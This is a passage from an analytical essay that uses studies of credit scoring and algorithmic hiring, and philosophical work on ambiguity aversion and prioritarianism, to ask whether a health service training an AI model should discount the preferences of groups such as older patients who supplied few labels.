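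No one can observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the mortgage. Blattner and Nelson therefore checked whether applicants fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as car loans and credit cards, within two years. They measured a credit score's accuracy by the chance that it ranks a random person who repays above a random person who defaults. Accuracy was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for low-income applicants than for richer ones.

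To find out why, they trained their own models on about 365,000 applicants. Fitting a separate model to each group barely changed the accuracy gap, and neither did reweighting the data so that the groups counted equally. The contents of the credit files mattered more. Scores ranked people correctly 72% of the time when their files listed one or two accounts, and 85% of the time when they listed 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts. Differences in file length, past defaults and types of loan explained about half the accuracy gap. Giving more weight to the older patients' 25 labels would likewise add no information about what older patients want.

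Blattner and Nelson then built a model of the lender's decision to estimate how much the noise harms applicants. In the model, the lender sees a credit score and a second signal representing everything else it knows, and approves applicants whose estimated risk is low enough. Blattner and Nelson estimated how often borderline applicants default by using the timing of regulators' inspections, since banks approve more loans in poorer areas shortly before an inspection. If ten extra loans lead to three extra defaults, for example, the borderline default rate is 30%.

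In one model of lending, the noise in credit scores has an estimated standard deviation 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. Lenders approved about 35% of minority applicants and over 50% of others. In the model, making the scores equally precise raises minority approvals by 8 percentage points, or about half the gap. Nearly half of this increase comes from fewer rejections of applicants whom a fully informed lender would approve. For low-income applicants, the same change raises approvals by only 0.8 percentage points, partly because lenders also reject some applicants they had approved by mistake. The inspection data are also weaker for this group.

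The lender in this model is risk-neutral, so the noise lowers approvals without any deliberate caution. But uncertainty about an applicant's risk still raises the average probability of default, an effect called a Jensen gap. Blattner and Nelson convert risk into a probability of default with the same S-shaped curve that the Bradley–Terry model uses, and this curve is convex where defaults are rare. If the log odds of default are known to be −3, the probability of default is 4.7%. If they are equally likely to be −2 or −4, the average probability is 6.9%. A lender that cares only about average profit should therefore be stricter with the uncertain applicant.

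Rejection can also keep a credit file thin, because someone without a loan can't build a record of repaying one. Blattner and Nelson warn that unequal access to credit could therefore produce unequal data in the future.

### A bonus for uncertainty in hiring

An employer could break this cycle by deliberately choosing some applicants it knows little about. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) tested this idea on 88,666 applications for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science at a large American company. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants based on their applications alone. Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants but under 5% of hires.

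Li and colleagues trained a standard algorithm on past interviews to estimate how likely an applicant was to be hired if interviewed. A second algorithm began with the same estimate and added a bonus for uncertainty:

$$\text{score} = \text{estimate} + 1.96\sqrt{(x-\bar x)^\top V^{-1}(x-\bar x)}$$

Here $x$ lists the applicant's characteristics, $\bar x$ is their average, and $V$ measures how much they vary in the training data. The bonus is large for applicants with unusual characteristics, such as a rare combination of degree and work history. Xiong and colleagues subtract a similar measure from the rewards of responses, so this algorithm is close to pessimism with the sign reversed.

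Each algorithm chose as many applicants from 2018 and early 2019 as the recruiters had interviewed.

| Who chose | Black or Hispanic share of those chosen | Estimated share hired if interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard algorithm | 4.2% | 32% |
| Algorithm with bonus | 24.3% | 27% |

The standard algorithm more than halved the Black and Hispanic share, although it subtracted nothing for uncertainty. The uncertainty bonus raised the share well above the recruiters' level but lowered estimated quality by about five points. When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender from the data, the algorithm with the bonus still chose 14% Black or Hispanic applicants. They also tried the standard algorithm with a quota that matched the applicant pool, but only about 10% of the people it chose would have been hired. They didn't test a penalty for uncertainty, so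 the study doesn't show how much further one would have lowered the Black and Hispanic share.

"Quality" here means that the company would make an offer and the applicant would accept, so this measure includes any bias in the company's later decisions. It is also unknown for applicants who never had an interview. Li and colleagues therefore checked their estimates in three ways.

The researchers first looked only at people the company had interviewed. They ranked these people with each algorithm and with a model of the recruiters' choices, then compared each algorithm's top half with the model's. For the algorithm with the bonus, the company had hired 17% of the people who were only in the algorithm's top half and 6% of those who were only in the model's.

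The percentages in the table come from the second check, which estimates the prospects of applicants who weren't interviewed from similar applicants who were. These estimates could be misleading if recruiters noticed something missing from the data, but the recruiters never met the applicants and saw little beyond the data. If they had been spotting hidden strengths, we would also expect the people chosen by stricter recruiters to be more likely to be hired, and they weren't.

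For the third check, Li and colleagues used the company's random assignment of applicants to recruiters. Some applicants got an interview only because their recruiter was lenient. Among them, the company hired 8.5% of those with high scores from the algorithm with the bonus and 6.3% of those with low scores. The standard errors are 2.6 and 1.2 points, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

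The main reason to add a bonus is to learn from the people selected because of it, but Li and colleagues saw no clear learning by either algorithm in the 16 months of real data. They could update the algorithms only with applicants whom recruiters had also interviewed. In a simulation where Black applicants' prospects improved sharply, the algorithm with the bonus detected the change sooner than the standard one. In simulations where a group's prospects worsened, it selected fewer applicants from that group once it had learned of the decline.

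Adding a bonus to poorly measured responses makes sense when choosing them produces new data. The health service's dataset is complete before training starts, so a bonus during training would expose patients to the errors that pessimism is meant to prevent. The service could use a bonus earlier, when deciding which responses to show older raters, because a bad choice at that stage would waste a label rather than give a patient a bad answer.

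### Being scored and being consulted

Suppose a 70-year-old with a thin credit file applies for a mortgage and also labels responses for the health service. The bank compares this person with other applicants. If it subtracts 0.15 from the score of everyone with a thin file, an applicant with an estimate of 0.65 drops to 0.50 and ranks below one with a full file and a score of 0.60. The health service uses the same person's labels to choose between responses. If it subtracts 0.15 from older patients' rewards for both A and B, they still prefer B by the same amount, and in the earlier example this deduction led the Nash rule to choose B.

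Lending and hiring therefore resemble option-specific deductions. An applicant with a thin file is like a response that older patients have rarely compared with others, such as one that opens with a recommendation. That response can lose to one with more data that the patients like less. The loss can perpetuate itself if the service samples its next comparisons from the trained model, because a response that the model has almost stopped giving will receive few new labels.

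We can learn little about group-wide deductions from the lending and hiring studies, because nobody in them combines several groups' preferences to make one choice for everyone. An applicant nearly always wants to be accepted, so a lower score can only hurt, but a lower reward estimate hurts older patients only if it leads the service to choose a response they like less.

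## Whether uncertainty about people's preferences should change how much they count

A deduction that happens to help older patients can still be unfair, because it makes the service's choice depend on how many labels each group supplied. A similar problem arises in medicine and public policy, where philosophers and economists have argued over how to choose for other people when we know much less about the effects on some of them than on others.

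### Caution on someone else's behalf

Suppose Ann will go blind without treatment. Her doctor can prescribe a familiar drug that works half the time, or a new one that will either cure her or do nothing, with no evidence about the odds. Jabarian (2020) uses this case in *The Moral Burden of Ambiguity Aversion* to explain a theory that Thomas Rowe and Alex Voorhoeve set out in *Egalitarianism under Severe Uncertainty* (2018). Rowe and Voorhoeve hold that the doctor may choose the familiar drug just because its odds are known. The evidence on the new drug supports only a range of probabilities, and a cautious person may give more weight to the unfavourable end. They call this attitude uncertainty aversion and consider it permissible but not required. Jabarian points out that decision theorists still dispute whether it is rational.

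The health service could give the same reason for lowering the scores of responses that older patients have rarely labelled. If it presents advice about medication in a way they misread, it will be accountable for the result. The rule also applies in the same way to every group, so younger patients would have had the larger deduction if they had supplied only 25 labels.

But the doctor's caution is for the benefit of Ann, the only person taking either drug, while the service's caution may benefit someone else. In the earlier choice between A and B, subtracting 0.05 from A and 0.25 from B led all three welfare functions to select A, the response that younger patients preferred. If the estimates were right, choosing A over B left older patients 0.15 worse off and younger patients 0.20 better off. Ann's case supports pessimism when choosing between two responses for the same people, but it gives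 no reason to count one group's uncertain gain for less than another group's well-measured gain.

The rule also isn't fair merely because it names no group. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) distinguishes equal treatment before an uncertainty resolves from equal treatment afterwards. A randomised medical trial treats patients equally beforehand, because each has the same chance of each treatment, and unequally afterwards. The paper notes that this combination makes a trial informative. Unequal deductions would be fair in the same sense if chance had decided which group supplied few labels, but in real datasets the causes include software that older raters found hard to use and instructions that required some English. Unlike the unequal treatment in a trial, unequal deductions also produce no information once the dataset is complete.

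### The objection from equal claims

Otsuka and Voorhoeve argue in *Equality versus Priority* that the strength of a person's claim to a benefit depends on how much they would gain and how badly off they would otherwise be, compared with others who might benefit instead. On this view, the number of preference labels doesn't affect the claim, so a rule that uses that number can treat people with equal claims differently.

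Suppose one policy gives younger patients a reward of 0.7 and older patients 0.5, and a second policy does the reverse. The policies tie under both the sum and the Nash rule, as d'Aspremont and Gevers's condition that swapping people's places must not matter requires. If the service takes 0.15 off the older patients' reward under each policy, the Nash rule selects the second policy, which favours them, by 0.275 to 0.245. If it instead takes 0.05 off their reward under the first policy and 0.25 off under the second, the sum selects the first policy, which favours younger patients, by 1.15 to 0.95. These deductions depend on the preference labels the service has, so neither choice reflects anyone's claim.

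The deduction also depends on how the developer classifies people. Mahtani (2017) argues in *The ex ante pareto principle* that a person's prospects under a policy can depend on how we pick that person out. Mahtani says in *Frege's puzzle and the ex ante Pareto principle* that almost every policy choice allows rival descriptions of the same population. Suppose women supplied half of the health service's labels, and the estimated reward is 0.6 for every group. Subtracting two standard errors lowers a 70-year-old woman's reward by 0.20 if the service classifies her as an older patient, and by about 0.03 if it classifies her as a woman.

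A defender of deductions can point out that the service observes only estimates of people's claims, and that acting on a wrong estimate doesn't help older patients. But an unbiased estimate already allows for errors in both directions. If the older patients' reward for B is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.8, counting it as 0.65 gives each possibility its proper weight. Counting it as less than 0.65 needs a further reason. The optimiser's tendency to select overestimates is such a reason, but it justifies only a correction about as large as the expected overestimate, for whichever group's estimates are too high.

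### Uncertainty as a burden

In Rowe and Voorhoeve's egalitarian theory, a decision-maker should improve people's prospects, raise total well-being, and reduce inequality both in prospects and in how well people end up. Facing severe uncertainty lowers the value of a person's prospects, and Rowe and Voorhoeve call this a burden. If one person bears more of this burden than another, the decision-maker has a reason to reduce that inequality.

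They value a prospect by taking the lowest and highest expected well-being that the evidence allows, and weighting them:

$$\text{value} = \alpha \times \text{lowest} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{highest}$$

An $\alpha$ above ½ expresses caution. In the example Jabarian summarises, Ann and Bea each have a lifetime well-being of 50 if they go blind and 80 if a treatment cures them. The table uses an $\alpha$ of 0.6.

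| Chance of a cure | Expected well-being | Value of the prospect |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be 50% | 65 | 65 |
| Somewhere from 25% to 75% | 57.5 to 72.5 | 63.5 |
| Unknown | 50 to 80 | 62 |

Suppose one plan gives Ann a treatment with unknown odds and Bea a treatment with a known 50% chance of success. Another plan gives each of them a treatment whose chance of success is between 25% and 75%. The values total 127 under either plan, but Rowe and Voorhoeve prefer the second, which divides the burden equally.

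Rowe and Voorhoeve's reasoning has the same structure as a group-wide deduction under the Nash rule, where uncertainty lowers a group's score and concern for inequality then gives its gains more weight. They agree with the advocates of discounting that uncertainty lowers the value of someone's prospects, but they treat this as a reason to do more for that person, for instance by insuring them against a bad result or finding out more about the odds. For the health service, finding out more would mean collecting more labels from older patients.

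Jabarian objects that the theory recommends the wrong treatment when a patient needs two doses. The treatment succeeds if two draws of a ball, with replacement, match in colour. The familiar medicine is an urn with 50 black and 50 white balls, so two draws match half the time. The new medicine is an urn with an unknown share $p$ of black balls, and two draws from it match with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

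This is never below one half, so taking the new medicine twice is at least as good whatever the urn contains. A doctor who avoids the unknown urn at each dose gives up that advantage, but can keep it by assessing both doses together. The example is a reason to apply caution to a whole policy, since deducting from each response's estimated reward separately can miss how the errors combine.

### Ex ante and ex post prioritarianism

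Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is, however other people are doing. They usually express this by adding up a concave function $f$ of each person's well-being $u_i$. When well-being is uncertain, they can apply the function at two different points:

$$\text{ex ante: } \sum_i f\big(\mathbb{E}[u_i]\big) \qquad\qquad \text{ex post: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i f(u_i)\Big]$$

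The ex ante version averages each person's possible levels of well-being before applying the function, while the ex post version applies the function to each possible level and then averages the results.

Otsuka and Voorhoeve give the example of a parent whose only child, Cathy, has a 50% chance of developing a disability. The family can move to the city, which has specialist care, or to a suburb, where Cathy would thrive if she stayed healthy. The scores below use the square root as the concave function.

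| Cathy's well-being | City | Suburb |
|---|---|---|
| If healthy | 60 | 70 |
| If disabled | 39 | 30 |
| Average | 49.5 | 50 |
| Ex ante score | 7.04 | 7.07 |
| Ex post score | 7.00 | 6.92 |

The ex ante view selects the suburb because it scores the suburb the same as a guaranteed 50. The ex post view selects the city because the Jensen gap lowers the suburb's score to that of a guaranteed 47.9. So uncertainty about a person's well-being lowers their contribution to the total only on the ex post view. A designer chooses between the two views when deciding whether to average the older patients' plausible rewards before taking logarithms (ex ante) or after (ex post). With a prudent function such as the logarithm, a lower contribution doesn't necessarily mean less influence.

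Otsuka and Voorhoeve criticise both views. Under the ex post view, a parent should choose the city, even though the suburb is better for Cathy on average and the choice affects nobody else's well-being. However things turned out, a parent who chose the suburb could tell her that it was the best choice for her given the evidence at the time.

The ex ante view goes wrong when one child's outcome depends on the other's. Suppose Frank and Gwyneth each have a 50% chance of disability, and exactly one of them will develop it. Each has an average of 50 in the suburb and 49.5 in the city, so the suburb is better on the ex ante view. But the parent already knows that in the suburb the disabled child will have 30 instead of 39, while the healthy child will have 70 instead of 60. Otsuka and Voorhoeve would choose the city.

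Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, states the principle behind this objection. If we would prefer one option whatever the truth turned out to be, we should choose it now, because an omniscient adviser who shared our values would recommend it. A prioritarian using this square-root function would choose the city if they knew which child would be disabled, whichever child it was. The ex ante view violates the principle, and the ex post view satisfies it.

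### Risk to a person and ignorance about a person

Cathy's health is still undecided when her parent chooses, whereas older patients mostly have their tastes already and the service just hasn't learned them. Stefánsson's *Identified Person "Bias" as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances* considers new evidence that a person, Daphne, is more likely to survive than we believed. Apart from her pleasure at the news, the evidence doesn't make her better off: "the world is and was all along better for her than we thought". By the same reasoning, deleting half of the older patients' labels would increase the standard error without making them worse off, unless it changed what the assistant gave them.

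A related dispute is whether exposing someone to a risk can itself be a harm. John Oberdiek argues that it can, because it may leave people with too few safe options. He defines risk by the evidence a reasonable person would use. *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* denies that exposure is itself a harm when the risk exists only relative to someone's evidence. Even on Oberdiek's account, a shortage of labels doesn't by itself take any safe options away from older patients.

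Rowe and Voorhoeve's argument therefore applies only in part. They define uncertainty by what a decision-maker can rationally believe, which would cover uncertainty about a settled fact, such as an undetected gene that determines whether Ann's drug will work. Ann doesn't know about the gene either, so she has reason to want insurance. Older patients, however, know whether they like answers that open with a recommendation. They have a strong case for being asked, but they don't share the service's uncertainty about their tastes. They may still face a higher risk of getting answers they dislike, but the size of that disadvantage depends on the policy, and a deduction can increase or reduce it.

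The ex post view carries over more easily because it doesn't treat uncertainty as a harm. If the older patients' true reward is either 0.5 or 0.7, the service averages the moral values of those two levels. The calculation doesn't depend on whether chance has already determined which level is the true one.

On the ex ante view, learning a fact that is already settled can lower the expected score. Suppose Cathy's family has already moved to the suburb, and a test then reveals whether a gene she was born with will cause the disability. The ex ante score changes from 7.07 to either 8.37 or 5.48, which average 6.92, so the parent should expect the score to fall even though the test doesn't change Cathy's health. Stefánsson's own theory values an increase in someone's survival chance more when that chance is low. Stefánsson warns that using an observer's probabilities in this theory would similarly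 produce an arguably problematic aversion to information.

Not knowing who will be harmed is different from not knowing whether anyone will be. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) discusses a case from Michael Otsuka in which a government must either cause Bob Johnson of Florida to lose a leg or release dust over California. The dust will kill exactly one of 40 million residents, a person with a rare genetic trait. If we discount each Californian's complaint by their apparent chance of death, it becomes much weaker than Bob's. Steuwer replies that the victim's fate is already settled, so their complaint keeps its full strength even though we can't identify them. If a truly random wheel picked the victim instead, nobody would be certain to die before the spin, and Steuwer would allow the government to spare Bob's leg. Otsuka, in *Risking Life and Limb*, discounts complaints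 by the chance that someone suffers the harm, and would protect the Californians in both cases.

Suppose the service knows that a response will seriously mislead 1% of older patients because of a condition they already have, but can't tell which ones. Steuwer and Otsuka would both count those patients' complaints in full. If the service isn't sure that the response misleads anyone, Otsuka's rule multiplies the complaint by the probability that it does. This is ordinary averaging, with no deduction for the standard error, so it doesn't support using a lower confidence bound.

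### One parameter or two

A designer who cares about both inequality and uncertainty has to decide whether one setting should control both. In the Atkinson family, raising $\varepsilon$ from 1 to 5 gives low rewards more weight but also raises the older patients' deduction for noise from 0.008 to 0.04.

Concern for inequality and caution under uncertainty have different justifications, even where the algebra is the same. *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare* (2026) derives a measure of unequal opportunity with the same form as models of decisions under unknown probabilities. One version is exponential, like the effective reward of Hahami and colleagues. In the decision models, the function applies to a person's beliefs about which set of probabilities is correct. The measure of opportunity instead rests on an axiom about two types of people, a counterpart of the principle that a transfer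 from someone better off to someone worse off reduces inequality. We can accept that axiom without accepting any rule about beliefs. Rowe and Voorhoeve also separate the two concerns, requiring concern for inequality but leaving caution optional, so a designer who follows them must be able to set caution to zero.

Concern for inequality and caution about unknown odds can also conflict. Rowe and Voorhoeve compare a treatment that will cure either both Ann and Bea or neither, with unknown odds, to one that will cure exactly one of them. Concern for inequality favours the first treatment, because Ann and Bea share the same fate, while caution favours the second, because the number of cures is known. Rowe and Voorhoeve say the choice depends on how the decision-maker weighs the two concerns.

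A single concave function can't represent that balance. Voorhoeve discusses an example from the philosopher John Broome that compares two prospects. The first gives Ann and Bob either 1 each or 2 each, with equal probability. The second gives 1 to one of them and 2 to the other, and each is equally likely to get the 2. If the function is the square root, both prospects have an expected sum of 2.41, although only the second produces inequality.

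Fleurbaey proposes a rule that separates the two. For each possible outcome, we find the level of well-being that would be equally good if everyone had it, then average those levels:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(u_i)\right)\right]$$

With the square root, Broome's equal prospect scores 1.5 and the unequal one 1.46. When Cathy is the only person affected, the rule uses her average well-being and selects the suburb. For Frank and Gwyneth, it selects the city, by 48.9 to 47.9. Otsuka and Voorhoeve favour these choices.

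In the health service, suppose the younger patients' reward is known to be 0.6 and the older patients' is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.7. With the logarithm, Fleurbaey's rule lowers the older patients' reward by the equivalent of 0.004, half the usual deduction. This remaining deduction reflects the inequality between the groups, which exists whichever value is correct. A designer who also wants caution can replace the final average with Rowe and Voorhoeve's weighted value and choose $\alpha$ separately. Fleurbaey acknowledges that the rule rarely lets us evaluate one part of the population on its own. For example, the ranking of two policies that affect only older patients may depend on how well younger patients are doing.

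Defenders of a single function can reply that it is meant to give the moral value of each final outcome, not to express caution. On this view, uncertainty lowers the average value only because a loss from a given level matters more than an equal gain, which is also why inequality is bad. This approach satisfies Fleurbaey's principle about the omniscient adviser and still allows separate evaluations of each group.

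Fleurbaey objects that a single function overrides people's own attitudes to risk even when no inequality can arise. Suppose the choice is between everyone getting 0.6 for certain and an even chance that everyone gets 0.4 or everyone gets 0.81. The gamble has the higher average, 0.605, but summing logarithms scores it the same as a guaranteed 0.57 and so rejects it. The objection is weaker for preference labels, because older patients who know what they like aren't taking a gamble, so the service isn't overriding their attitudes to risk.

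The reply is weak here for a different reason. It needs a scale of well-being with a meaningful zero, and the Bradley–Terry scale has none, so the size of the logarithm's deduction depends partly on a convention unrelated to older patients' well-being. The reply also cannot justify the much larger deductions under a lower confidence bound. Concern for low outcomes alone would produce deductions that large only if $\varepsilon$ were so high that the rule was close to max-min. Anyone who wants such large deductions without giving extreme priority to the worst-off group has to defend caution separately.
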